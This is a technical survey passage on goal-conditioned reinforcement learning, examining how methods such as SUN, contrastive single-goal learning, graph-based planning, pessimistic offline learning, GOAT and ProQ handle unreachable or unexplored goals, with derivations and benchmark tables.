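All of these targets were reachable, and the generator kept adding paths to the point mazes until enough of them led to the target. The proof that bounds DISCOVER's learning time also assumes that a path exists. If the final goal were behind a solid wall, the second bracket would keep drawing the agent to places that seemed close to it, and the experiments don't show how long this would continue.

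### SUN: combining value with novelty

Yang and colleagues designed SUN for cases where some goals in the agent's record are unreachable. In their example with two isolated rooms, episodes start in the second room less often, so its tiles have fewer visits. An agent that starts in the first room and chooses goals by novelty alone will head for an unreachable tile in the second. If it chooses by value alone, it stays where it is, because no goal is easier to reach than its current position. SUN divides value by visit count, V(s, g)/n(g), which favours rarely visited tiles in the first room.

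Unreachable goals have a value of exactly 0 according to the paper's theorem, so SUN scores them 0 however new they are. The current state has a positive score, so an agent with exact values never picks an unreachable goal.

With exact values, distance has little effect on the choice between reachable goals. At γ = 0.99, SUN ranks a goal above one with twice as many visits even if it is up to 69 steps further away. The ratio therefore mostly filters out unreachable goals and ranks the rest by novelty. Learned values penalise distance more because the critic tends to underestimate the value of distant goals. Yang and colleagues attribute some of SUN's balance between near and far goals to this error.

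The guarantee no longer holds once the values are learned. An unreachable goal u beats a reachable goal r whenever

V̂(s, u) > V̂(s, r) · n(u)/n(r),

where V̂ is the learned estimate. If r has a value of 0.75 and 20 visits and u has 10 visits, any estimate above 0.375 for u is enough. After 200 visits to r, an estimate of 0.0375 is enough. Failed attempts at u don't add to its visits, so the same small error matters more as the agent explores the places it can reach. SUN depends on training to reduce the error faster than this threshold falls.

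SUN's training gives the critic a good chance of learning which goals are blocked. In the gridworlds, half of the training examples match a recorded step with a random goal from the whole record. Many of these examples have the step in one room and the goal in another, and none of them succeed.

When Yang and colleagues used the same network layers to process both the agent's state and its goal, tiles that looked similar got similar representations. The network then gave positive values to goals that looked close but were unreachable. Separate layers for states and goals made it much easier to learn accurate values.

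### SUN's test environments

Yang and colleagues built three gridworlds to test goal selection:

- ThreeRoom has three isolated rooms. Episodes start in each of the first two 47.5% of the time and in the third only 5% of the time.
- FourRoomStuck has one room that the agent can enter but never leave. One-way tiles restrict its movement inside, and random moves near an entrance can push it in by accident.
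- GridMaze has a narrow passage near the start that the agent can only get through by moving diagonally.

The experiment compared SUN with AdaGoal, DISCOVER without its final-goal term, and random actions, using 20 random seeds. The table gives averages over all of training, so a method scores higher if it explores sooner. Coverage is the share of the goal space the agent has visited. Evenness, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how uniformly the agent spreads its visits.

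| Environment and measure | SUN | AdaGoal | DISCOVER | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreeRoom, coverage | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| ThreeRoom, evenness | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| FourRoomStuck, coverage | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| FourRoomStuck, evenness | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.915 |
| GridMaze, coverage | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| GridMaze, evenness | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.910 |
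| Mountain Car, coverage | 0.645 | 0.481 | 0.366 | 0.129 |
| Larger ant maze, coverage | 0.323 | 0.186 | 0.247 | 0.047 |
| 13 environments, coverage (average of the middle half of runs) | 0.860 | 0.787 | 0.742 | 0.402 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the methods in the gridworlds, where even random actions soon visit every state, so how evenly an agent visits states is more informative. In ThreeRoom, AdaGoal and DISCOVER both visited states less evenly than random actions did, and SUN did so only slightly more evenly. Yang and colleagues attribute AdaGoal's result to its frequent choice of unreachable goals, and DISCOVER's to a preference for goals near the start. SUN's advantage in coverage is much larger in Mountain Car and the ant maze.

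Yang and colleagues also counted how often each method chose an unreachable goal. On average across ThreeRoom and FourRoomStuck, SUN chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as a rule based on novelty alone, and did so only early in training. AdaGoal kept choosing them throughout training. The evidence on DISCOVER is less clear. According to the paper's text, it chose unreachable goals much more often than SUN, but according to a figure caption, it measures reachability effectively.

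The eightfold difference measures behaviour, so it doesn't mean that SUN's estimates were eight times better. A rule based on value alone never chose an unreachable goal, because it always chose the agent's current position. By the end of training in the gridworlds, SUN was also choosing goals about one step away, which makes unreachable goals easy to avoid. Maps of SUN's learned values in FourRoomStuck are more direct evidence of their accuracy. From inside the room with no exit, the values for goals outside it were close to 0, as they should be.

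### Dropping a goal when its value falls

A reachable goal can become unreachable during an episode, for instance if the agent slips into the room with no exit. SUN therefore re-estimates the goal's value at every step. If the estimate is lower than when the agent chose the goal, the agent draws 256 new candidates from its record and chooses again.

This rule relies on the fact that, when values are exact and actions are deterministic, each step on the shortest route multiplies the goal's value by 1/γ. The value therefore never falls, and the agent keeps its goal. If the value does fall, either the agent has moved away from the goal or its original estimate was wrong.

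The rule worked well in FourRoomStuck, where a version of SUN that kept the same goal all episode did poorly. Across the 13 environments, that version had a coverage of 0.825, compared with 0.860 for the full method. A version that could switch to a better-scoring goal at every step avoided getting stuck with bad goals but switched too often, and its coverage was 0.835.

But the rule can miss a barrier that the critic's estimates don't yet reflect. Suppose an agent in world B has visited cell 8 in episodes that started there, and now chooses it as a goal from cell 0. With the extrapolated values at γ = 0.95, its estimate is 0.66 when it chooses the goal and rises to 0.86 as it walks to cell 5. The agent then pushes at the wall and won't drop the goal until training has lowered the estimate by about a quarter, back to 0.66.

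For small state spaces, Yang and colleagues describe a filter that doesn't depend on values and admits a goal only if the agent has observed a chain of moves leading there from the start. The filter keeps the agent from ever selecting an unreachable goal, but it also excludes cell 8 in world A until the door first opens. As with TUCRL, something else has to make the agent keep trying the door.

Without this filter, a rule that adds a bonus for rarely pursued goals would select each unreachable goal on the order of

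log(SAT/δ)/ε²

times before the bonus became small, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps, δ the allowed chance of error and ε the target accuracy. For 100 states, four actions, a million steps, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300 attempts per goal.

### Success ceilings and wasted attempts

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds, which can be misleading if some goals are unreachable. In the Cliff Walking task that Åström and colleagues use, even a perfect agent reaches only 79% of the cells. A tester who doesn't know this could conclude that the agent needs more training because it fails at one goal in five. An agent that reaches 29 of the 48 cells scores 60%, although it reaches 76% of the cells that can be reached.

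Dividing by the number of reachable goals corrects the measure of skill, but the score still doesn't measure overconfidence. An agent that gives every cliff cell a value of 0 would get the same score as one that gives them all 0.9, if both were equally good at reaching the other cells.

The share of attempts spent on cliff cells also understates how much time the agent wastes. If an agent practises on all 48 cells equally, takes ten steps on average to reach a normal cell, and gives up on a cliff cell after 100, the cliff cells account for 21% of its attempts but 72% of its steps. MEGA and SUN would avoid this waste even with bad value estimates, because they only choose goals from cells the agent has occupied, and it never occupies a cliff cell.

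SUN's results for Mountain Car have a similar ceiling, because Yang and colleagues calculate coverage as if the car could reach every combination of position and velocity. A coverage of 0.645 may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. The comparison between methods is still fair because the same ceiling applies to all of them.

The benchmarks differ in how much they reveal about wasted attempts.

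| Test | Main measure | Evidence about wasted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA's mazes and robot tasks | Success at the user's goals | Share of self-set goals reached, with no separation of unreachable and difficult goals |
| SVGG | Average success over all valid goals | None from this measure, which leaves out invalid goals |
| DISCOVER's mazes and robot tasks | Success at one final goal | None from this measure |
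| SUN's continuous tasks | Coverage and evenness | Share of self-set goals reached |
| ThreeRoom and FourRoomStuck | Coverage and evenness | Share of chosen goals that are unreachable |
| Cliff Walking | Success rate, at most 79% over all cells | None from this measure |

The share of self-set goals that an agent reaches is hard to interpret, even when researchers report it. MEGA loosens its filter when the agent succeeds too often, and DISCOVER aims for a success rate of about 50%, so both produce many failures by design.

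Only ThreeRoom and FourRoomStuck count attempts at goals known to be unreachable. But SUN and the competing methods draw candidate goals from the agent's record, so these counts cover blocked goals the agent has visited before, not goals it has never achieved.

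## Intervention experiments: commanding a goal the agent has never achieved

In the exploration benchmarks, agents mostly chose goals from states they had already visited. An experimenter can test how an agent treats a goal it has never achieved by commanding that goal from the first episode and watching what happens as the agent keeps failing. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, did this in mazes, and in one experiment they commanded a goal that did not exist.

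### One goal in every episode

An agent trained with single-goal contrastive learning pursues the same distant goal in every episode, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals along the way. It still reached a 98% success rate in a continuous maze with four rooms.

The agent learns a unit-length vector ψ(s) for each state and φ(s, a) for each state-action pair. Contrastive training moves φ(s, a) toward the vectors of later states on the same path and away from those of other states. The agent scores an action for goal g by the inner product φ(s, a)·ψ(g), which serves as the contrastive critic's output f. It picks actions with probability proportional to exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(g)/τ), where τ controls how random the choice is.

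The key quantity is ψ(s)·ψ(g), which measures how closely a state resembles the goal. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

### Resemblance as a reward

The first theorem connects the agent's scores to this resemblance. It assumes that training has made the vector for each action equal to the average vector of the states that follow it:

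φ(s, a) = E[ψ(s_f)],

where s_f is a future state and nearer states count for more. Taking the inner product of both sides with ψ(g) gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t ψ(s_t)·ψ(g)].

Apart from the constant 1 − γ, the right side is the total discounted reward of an agent that receives a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g) at every step. The agent therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal.

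Taken literally, the assumption that φ(s, a) equals the average of the future states' vectors holds only if those vectors are all the same, because an average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1. Bastankhah and colleagues derive this case for paths that have no states in common. For vectors spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, they show that φ(s, a) is proportional to the average, which is enough because multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

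They also tested the theorem by intervening on trained agents. When they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal, it went to the nearest region with high resemblance, even if a shorter path led to the goal itself. When they gave a patch of the top-right room the goal's own vector, the agent visited that room much more often and frequently detoured through the patch on its way to the real goal. When they gave every state in a room the vector −ψ(g), the agent avoided the room and found another route. Resemblance thus affects where the agent goes, whether or not it reflects the real chance of reaching the goal.

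### How failed paths lose their resemblance

If resemblance never changed, an agent could stay forever in a place that merely looked like the goal. The second theorem describes why this need not happen. It makes these assumptions:

- The goal's vector, z = ψ(g), stays fixed, and the goal never appears in the data.
- Every other vector starts as c·z plus its own random noise, with the same nonzero c for all of them.
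- The vectors have many dimensions, the training batches are large and the learning rate is small.

With high probability, training then settles at a point where

φ(s_i, a_i)·z = ψ(s_f,i)·z = 0

for every recorded action i and the future state paired with it.

The proof follows a single update. Training changes the vector φ_i for action i by

η(ψ_i − Σ_j p_ij ψ_j),

where η is the learning rate and p_ij is the weight the model currently gives to matching action i with future state j. All the ψ vectors have the same component c along z, and the weights add up to 1, so the change along z is c − c = 0. The update only adds to the other components, which makes the vector longer. The algorithm then rescales it to length 1, and this shrinks the component along z. If each update lengthened the vectors by 1%, a resemblance of 0.9 would fall to about 0.33 after 100 updates and below 0.05 after 300.

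Features shared by all the states don't help distinguish one state from another, and fixed-length vectors have no spare capacity to encode them. Training therefore reduces the goal's resemblance to the states as a side effect, even though no training example includes the goal.

This depends on the goal's vector staying fixed while the other vectors change. Bastankhah and colleagues consider that assumption realistic when the states are far from the goal and the network is flexible enough. It is less safe near a barrier. If a network gives cells 5 and 8 of the corridor similar vectors because their numbers are close, training on cell 5 will also change the vector for cell 8, and the two vectors may stay almost as similar as before.

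### Commanding a goal that does not exist

For the unreachable-goal experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the neural network with a table that stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state. They also told the agent where every action leads, so it could score an action by the vector of the next state. The goal was a random vector z that belonged to no state in the four-room maze. Each state's vector started as a noisy copy of z, so at first every state looked like the goal to the agent.

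Early in training, the agent explored widely. The bottom-left room, where it started, was the first to stop resembling the goal, and the agent moved on to rooms that still looked promising. It explored the top-right room last, eventually covering the whole maze.

Late in training, the resemblance was close to zero everywhere, so it no longer favored one direction over another. The agent wandered at random until the experiment ended.

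The theorem did not guarantee this result, because the agent discovers the rooms one after another, which breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. In the proof, the vectors for different examples also end up perpendicular to one another, but a 16-dimensional space can hold only 16 such vectors. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that new rooms helped because their vectors started close to z, and the older rooms' vectors had to move further away to remain distinct.

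The effect requires vectors but not a neural network. When the researchers instead stored a separate number for how much each pair of states resembled each other, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find a real goal. In a continuous maze with a neural network, they made the agent always move in one compass direction, and resemblance to the goal fell along the paths it took.

These results are good evidence that overconfidence is not permanent, at least for this type of agent. The agent initially treated every state as if it were the goal, but it corrected this error by learning from its own failures. UCRL, by contrast, remains optimistic about an unreachable state no matter how long it trains.

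### Exploring with random goals

The correction depends on the experience the agent collects. Bastankhah and colleagues compared the single-goal agent with one that received a new random vector as its goal in every episode. Both started with the same table, in which two small patches of the maze had vectors perpendicular to z.

After 9,000 episodes, the single-goal agent was still avoiding the patches because they looked unlike its goal. The random-goal agent walked through them, adding their states to its record. This made the component along z useful for telling the patches apart from the rest of the maze, so training favored keeping it. Even at the end of training, resemblance to z did not approach zero, and the agent often got stuck in small areas where the resemblance was slightly higher.

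An agent that practises on other goals can therefore keep an inflated estimate for one it rarely pursues. However, the practice goals here were random vectors, whereas most agents draw theirs from states they have achieved, so the comparison doesn't directly test those agents. The single-goal agent's behaviour also has a drawback, because if a real goal had been inside one of the patches, the agent would have looked there last.

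The agent can learn from experience it didn't collect itself. In another experiment, a single-goal learner trained on experience collected by another single-goal agent and learned to reach a real goal consistently. When it trained on experience collected by two classical exploration algorithms, it succeeded only some of the time.

### Unreachable or just not found

The agent in the maze has not learned that its goal is unreachable. The second theorem requires only that the goal is missing from the data, which is also true of an unexplored goal. If someone commands cell 9 in the corridor and the agent has seen only cells 0 to 5, the theorem predicts a resemblance of zero in both world A and world B.

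Under the contrastive critic's formula, a score of 0 means that the goal is no more likely after this action than it is in general, which is different from a goal value of 0. If a goal occurs elsewhere in the data, the critic's score can't represent certainty that it is unreachable from here, because the score would have to be minus infinity and the inner product of two unit vectors can't go below −1.

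The agent has learned that the goal was not in the places where it looked. This is sensible, because the agent can still recover if it was wrong. Suppose it wanders at random through cells 0 to 5 in world A. About one step in twelve is then a push at the door, so the door opens after roughly 1,200 steps on average. Cell 6 would be new and might still resemble the goal, which would draw the agent onward. Bastankhah and colleagues found that the pattern reversed once the agent solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Before the first success, the states it visited most came to resemble the goal less than other states did, and afterwards they resembled it more.

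The agent already knew where each action led, and its goal was nowhere in the maze, so it never had to decide whether a barrier was permanent. The experiment therefore does not show how the agent would behave at a wall whose effect it had to discover. The agent also had no way to stop or report failure, so its random walk at the end is not evidence that it still expected to succeed.

With a neural network, the agent may give up on places it has never visited. Bastankhah and colleagues added a third dimension to the continuous maze. The agent could move freely along it, but doing so didn't help it reach the goal. The single-goal agent visited about 40% of this larger space in 300,000 steps, compared with 65% for an agent that seeks novelty. The researchers suspect that when the network learns to treat a visited state as less similar to the goal, it does the same for nearby states. Avoiding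 those states saved effort because the goal was elsewhere. If the only route had gone through the neglected region, the same effect would have made the agent underestimate a reachable goal.

### Goals held out of training

In an older experiment, *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) commanded goals that existed but had played no part in training. Their gridworld had two rooms, a door operated by switches and a block that the agent could push. Each of the about 5,700 goals was an exact picture of the gridworld. At every training step, the agent combined 32 recorded steps with 16 goals. Matthews and colleagues group this approach with contrastive learning because both teach an agent about many goals at once.

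Veeriah and colleagues held out a random 20% of the goals, which the agent could neither pursue nor use in its updates. In tests, it had 200 steps to reach each of these goals from a random starting state, and it reached about 60% of them. An agent that learned only about the goal it was pursuing did not generalise to the held-out goals at all.

The remaining 40% of goals were probably reachable, because agents that trained on all the goals mastered them all. The failures happened because the network didn't generalise well enough, but it could have given these goals either high or low values.

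The held-out goals were also less unfamiliar than their name suggests. The agent could still pass through those states while pursuing other goals, so many of them may have been achieved goals in the sense used here. The network processed states and goals with the same layers, and most held-out pictures differed only slightly from pictures it had trained on, for instance in the agent's position. The data has no similar pictures for a goal on the far side of an unopened door, so 60% probably overestimates how well an agent would do there.

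### When the agent cannot enter a reachable goal

An agent can also keep failing at goals it has practised. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents in small deterministic gridworlds where every goal was reachable and could come up in training. In the main setting, an open 8×8 grid, the average success rate was only 44%, and runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 26% to 67%.

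To find out why, Dash drew an arrow from each cell to the one the agent would enter next. A trained agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimated value, so each cell has exactly one arrow for a given goal. Following the arrows from any cell leads to an attractor, which is either the goal, another cell where the agent stays put, or a cycle that it repeats forever.

The last step into a goal must come from a neighbouring cell. Dash therefore defines local goal support as

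LGS(g) = (neighbours of g whose arrow points to g) / (all neighbours of g).

If LGS is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere else, however much time it has. In the main setting, a rule that predicts failure whenever LGS is at most 0.5 caught 93% of the goals with a success rate below 25%, and 92% of its predictions were correct.

Good support around the goal is not enough, because distant cells may lead to a different attractor. Dash sorted 7,760 pairs of a trained agent and a goal into four groups.

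| Pattern of arrows | Share of cases | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most cells lead to the goal | 17% | 94% |
| One other attractor captures most cells | 54% | 7% |
| Cells are split among several attractors | 25% | 24% |
| Mixed cases | 4% | 55% |

An agent that circles near a goal forever looks as persistent to an observer as one that pushes at a wall. The circling agent is incapable, since a better policy would reach the goal, but it could also be overconfident. It never reaches the goal from a cell that leads into a cycle, so if it estimates its chance of success from there as anything above 0, the estimate is too high.

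The arrows cannot settle this because they depend only on how the estimates rank. Suppose two neighbouring cells have values of 0.80 and 0.79, and all the cells around them have values of 0.70. The agent will step back and forth between the two, and it would do the same if the values were 0.080, 0.079 and 0.070.

Dash does not report the network's value estimates, but they would be easy to compare with the arrows. The number of arrows from a cell to the goal gives the true value under the agent's policy. The difference between that value and the network's output would measure overconfidence directly, without any further training.

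### A goal missing from the data

In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) came across a failure with a different cause, in a four-room maze of 13×13 cells. Their agent uses a world model, a network that represents each state as a vector and predicts how actions will change it. The agent plans by simulating sequences of actions and choosing one that ends at the goal.

Each training episode ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started from the goal state. To check what the model had learned, the researchers read the agent's position from the model's vectors. The estimated position was off by 10.5 cells when the agent was on the goal, compared with about 0.005 cells when it was on any other cell.

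The planner found no plan that seemed to end at the goal, and its success rate was 0.00. When Li, Fei and colleagues let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, the success rate rose to 1.00 in every run. The usual accuracy measures did not change, since they only covered states already in the data.

The missing state clearly caused the failure, but not through overconfidence. The goal was reachable, but no plan reached it in the model, so a goal value based on the model would have been too low. An agent that commits fully to an impossible goal would also have a success rate of 0.00, but its goal value would be too high.

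The same repair, adding the goal state to the data, could be used to test other agents. If the agent then succeeds, the goal was reachable and the agent had lacked information about it. If it still fails, the goal may be blocked or the policy may be poor.

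## Tests on fixed datasets: goals that no recorded path reaches

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded paths, so it can't correct an overestimate by pursuing the goal and failing.

Fixed datasets also make methods easier to compare. When agents explore for themselves, a method that overestimates its chance of reaching goals collects different data from one that doesn't. With a fixed dataset, every method learns from the same data, so any difference in how they treat unfamiliar goals comes from how they learn.

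### Goals that joined paths can reach

Suppose one recorded path leads from the hall to the dining room, and another from the dining room to the library. No recorded path leads from the hall to the library, but an agent can get there by following the first path and then the second. Researchers call this stitching. To find every goal that stitching can reach, one can draw an arrow for each recorded step and follow the arrows from the agent's current state.

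A goal that no chain of arrows reaches may be unexplored, blocked or impossible. As with the door and the wall, the record doesn't show which. A chain of arrows proves that a goal is reachable if each action always has the same result in a given state. When results are random, the chain may depend on several lucky outcomes. For example, a route through two doors that each open on 1% of pushes takes only two arrows, but an agent with one push at each door would get through both an average of once in 10,000 attempts.

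### Hills in the learned values

Some errors in goal values are detectable without knowing the true values, as Bagatella and Martius (2023) show in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*. They look for states that form a hill in the values for a goal. A state s is a hill if

max V(anywhere) > V(s) > max V(other states one step from s).

An agent that always moves to the highest-valued state nearby will stay at a local maximum if it can, even when a higher value exists more than one step away.

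Under the best possible policy, no state except the goal has a higher value than every state one step away, so any such hill in the learned values is an error. Away from the goal, a state's value is at most γ times the highest value one step away, so if it is above zero, some next state must have a higher value. If the goal is unreachable from s, the value is 0 at s and at every state the agent can reach from s, so the values there are flat.

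In world B, the extrapolated values for cell 8 are 0.81 in cell 4 and 0.86 in cell 5. The wall stops the agent from going further, so cell 5 is a hill. In world A, the same values contain no hill, because the agent can enter cell 6, which has a higher value. The estimate in cell 5 is still 0.71 too high, so looking for hills can miss an overestimate if the barrier sometimes lets the agent through. A hill also doesn't show whether its top is too high or its surroundings are too low.

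Bagatella and Martius collected their data with a curiosity-driven agent that headed for places where its predictions were least certain. It took 200,000 steps per task, which would be about two hours on a real robot. They then trained 30 goal-conditioned value functions for each of four simulated tasks. Failed attempts tended to pass over more local peaks in the learned values than successful ones did, most clearly in a large maze with goals in distant corners.

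Planning ahead can get an agent past a small local maximum in the value function. The planner simulated 15 steps with a learned model of the environment and chose the action sequence that ended at the highest value. This works if the agent can reach a higher-valued state within 15 steps, but the way out of a dead end in a maze can be much longer.

### Replacing one long estimate with many short ones

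Value estimates are generally more accurate for nearby goals, so a planner can replace one estimate for a distant goal with a chain of estimates for nearby ones. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019), by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, connects recorded states into a graph, using learned distances as the lengths of the links. The agent finds the shortest route to its goal and heads for the next state on that route.

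This is risky when a link is falsely short. Two states on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, so a network may estimate that they are only a step or two apart. A search for the shortest route will then return one that goes through the wall. A graph of 1,000 states has about a million possible links, so if only one in 10,000 is falsely short, there are about 100 false shortcuts the search can use.

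*Search on the Replay Buffer* trains an ensemble of value networks to make the distance estimates more robust. The ensemble exposes a false shortcut only if the networks give different estimates for that link, and they may not, as in the curve-fitting task.

Bagatella and Martius use a similar graph to correct the values themselves. They drop every link whose value is below a threshold, which they set as high as possible while keeping the agent connected to the goal. The corrected value is the product of the link values along the shortest route.

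Suppose the goal is just behind a wall, but the real route to it takes 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 0.37, but the network estimates 0.80 for a direct link to the goal. If the graph also contains ten accurate links of ten steps each along the real route, each has a value of about 0.90. The threshold then rises to 0.90, which removes the direct link, and the values of the ten links multiply to the correct 0.37. But if the network had given the direct link 0.95, the threshold would have risen to 0.95 and left only the direct link through the wall.

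In the maze, Bagatella and Martius compared the original values and the graph-based values with the exact values along the best routes to three goals. The original values had large local peaks, and for one goal high values "bled" across the map. The graph-based values were closer to the exact values. Such comparisons are rare in navigation tasks, but this one covers only three reachable goals in one maze.

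Planning with the corrected values also raised success rates considerably in the maze and in a task where the agent presses buttons in the right order. The subgoal method from *Search on the Replay Buffer* was ineffective on the same data and sometimes did worse than planning without a graph. Its subgoals were often so close that the agent slowed down to avoid overshooting them.

The rule lowers the threshold until the agent and the goal are connected, so the graph contains a route to every goal, including unreachable ones. The agent can identify a route to an unreachable goal as worthless only if the network gives the link across the barrier a value near 0.

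### The price of pessimism

Another approach is to lower the value of anything the dataset doesn't support. *Actionable Models* (2021), by Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, trains robots this way by relabeling recorded steps with random goals from the whole dataset and lowering the values of actions missing from it.

In the corridor, a fully pessimistic agent gives the untried push from cell 5 a value of 0, and with training its other estimates for cell 8 also fall to 0. This prevents the agent from giving high values to goals it can't reach, but it also makes the agent reject goals it could reach. Whether pessimism helps depends on how often unfamiliar goals are reachable, and the record doesn't contain that information.

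Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, measured this effect on a plane with no walls, where the agent moves a point up to one unit in each dimension per step. The recorded paths and goals lie mainly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lie all the way around that circle and around another of radius 20. The agent could reach every test goal by moving the point straight toward it.

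They trained a pessimistic value learner with a penalty α on the values of unsupported actions. At α = 0, the learner does ordinary value learning with hindsight relabelling. The table gives success rates for datasets of 10 and 50 noisy paths. The last row shows their own method, GOAT, which learns mainly by imitation.

| Method | 10 paths, radius 10 | 10 paths, radius 20 | 50 paths, radius 10 | 50 paths, radius 20 |
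|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 16% |
| α = 0.01 | 10% | 2% | 77% | 46% |
| α = 0.1 | 60% | 32% | 95% | 66% |
| α = 1 | 52% | 16% | 84% | 75% |
| α = 5 | 28% | 7% | 57% | 21% |
| GOAT | 94% | 69% | 100% | 92% |

Without pessimism, the agent overestimated unfamiliar actions and took odd paths. A moderate penalty helped a lot, but a strong one made the agent fail at goals it could have reached. With ten clean expert paths instead of noisy ones, none of the penalties raised success above 45% at radius 10 or 9% at radius 20, and the agent's paths stayed in the upper half of the plane.

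All of these goals are reachable, so the experiment measures the harm pessimism does but leaves out most of its benefit, such as keeping an agent from walking toward a walled-off goal. Some pessimism was still clearly better than none, because overestimating how well an action will work can ruin an agent's route to a reachable goal.

### Why weighted imitation reached further

GOAT copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be better. It never searches for unrecorded actions with high estimated values, so overestimates do less damage.

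Imitation also suits the open plane because the right action there is always to move toward the goal. A network can learn this rule from a few paths and apply it in any direction. If a wall blocked the way, the same rule would send the agent into it. GOAT's success therefore depends on the rule carrying over to new goals, which Yang, Lin and colleagues state as an assumption. That success also isn't evidence that GOAT's values for those goals are accurate.

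Their theory gives little assurance about goals that are absent from the data. It bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than an expert by

2R/(1 − γ)² · (imitation error + expert error + d + sampling error),

where R is the largest reward, "expert error" is the gap between the imitated policy and a true expert, and d measures how much the test goals differ from the training goals. With R = 1 and the γ = 0.98 used in the experiments, the first factor is 5,000. If no test goal occurs in training, d has its maximum value of 2, so the bound is at least 10,000. But the total discounted reward can never exceed 50, so the bound rules nothing out. The theory also recommends giving rare pairs of states and goals more weight, but this can't add pairs that are missing altogether.

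The researchers then ran tests on 26 simulated robot tasks, 17 of them with unfamiliar starting positions or goals. In one group of tasks, the robot moved a box only on the right side of a table in the recorded paths, but the tests also used the left side.

| Method | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% | 22.4 |
| Pessimistic value learning | 68.7% | 46.5% | 22.2 |
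| Ordinary value learning | 44.6% | 23.7% | 20.9 |
| Imitation without weights or relabelling | 59.5% | 21.7% | 37.8 |

Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that pessimism restrained generalisation in these robot tasks, but GOAT led the pessimistic method by 21.6 points on familiar tasks and by almost the same margin on unfamiliar ones. The robot results therefore show that GOAT was better overall. The open-plane results are stronger evidence that pessimism itself limits which goals an agent can reach.

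A milder form of pessimism even helped GOAT. When training penalised overestimates of value up to nine times as heavily as underestimates, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 67.9% to 70.9%. The researchers suspect that the lower estimates ranked the recorded actions more accurately.

### Favouring goals that look reachable

Random goals give an agent examples of failure, but they can fill its training data with pairs that teach it little about how to succeed. Yang and Pajarinen's reachability-weighted sampling draws goals at random and then favours those that a classifier predicts to be reachable.

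The classifier has examples of reachable pairs, taken from single recorded paths, but no confirmed examples of unreachable ones. If it treated every random pair as unreachable, it would learn to reject many goals that stitching could reach. Yang and Pajarinen correct for this using the share η of random pairs that are reachable:

average over random pairs = η · (average over reachable pairs) + (1 − η) · (average over unreachable pairs).

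We can estimate the first term on the right from the known reachable pairs. Subtracting this estimate leaves the contribution of the unreachable pairs, so we don't need to identify them.

The correction works best if the known reachable pairs resemble the other reachable pairs. But a state and goal from the same path tend to be close together, while a goal that requires stitching paths together may be much further away, so the classifier can still misclassify distant goals as unreachable. Its only input is the agent's value estimate, so it also can't detect an unreachable goal if the network gives it the same value as a reachable one.

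The method improved performance on six robot manipulation tasks. In one, where a robot hand turns a block, the improvement over the baseline was nearly 50%. These tasks don't test whether the method would avoid false shortcuts in a maze. If the value network also trained on the favoured pairs, its training data would contain fewer failures, which could bring back the overestimates that random goals help to prevent.

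### Treating everything outside the data as unreachable

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that treats missing evidence in the opposite way. Its method, ProQ, places landmarks throughout a maze and plans routes between them, and the classifier keeps the landmarks out of the walls.

It learns from recorded states, which count as valid, and from artificial ones, which count as invalid. The artificial states lie on a line through two recorded states s and g, either between them or beyond s:

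(1 − α)s + αg and (1 + β)s − βg,

with α and β drawn at random between 0 and 1. If an artificial state coincides with a recorded one, training gives priority to the valid label.

In the corridor, with s = 5, g = 0 and β = 0.6, the second formula gives 8. Training therefore labels cell 8 invalid, whether a wall, a door or nothing lies between cells 5 and 6. By design, the classifier treats unexplored goals as unreachable. The paper's guarantee for the classifier assumes that every reachable state is close to a recorded one, so it does not apply when reachable regions are unexplored.

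This assumption was reasonable for the mazes in the experiments, where a million recorded steps covered the corridors well. The classifier's boundary closely followed the walls. Without the classifier, many landmarks drifted outside the maze, and the planner could route the agent through regions that didn't exist. Kobanda and colleagues show this on a map but don't report how much the success rate fell.

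Like SVGG's classifier, this one accepts blocked goals that the agent has visited from another starting point. It also doesn't screen the user's goal, which goes directly into the graph of landmarks.

For blocked goals, ProQ relies on its learned distance, which can differ by direction. Training holds each recorded step to a length of about 1 and pushes random pairs of states apart, toward about 500 steps. The distance also obeys the triangle inequality,

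d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

If 40 recorded steps link two states, even across several paths, the learned distance between them can't rise much above 40. The distance has no such limit when no recorded steps link the states. A well-trained distance of this kind should therefore separate stitched goals from all others, at least among recorded states.

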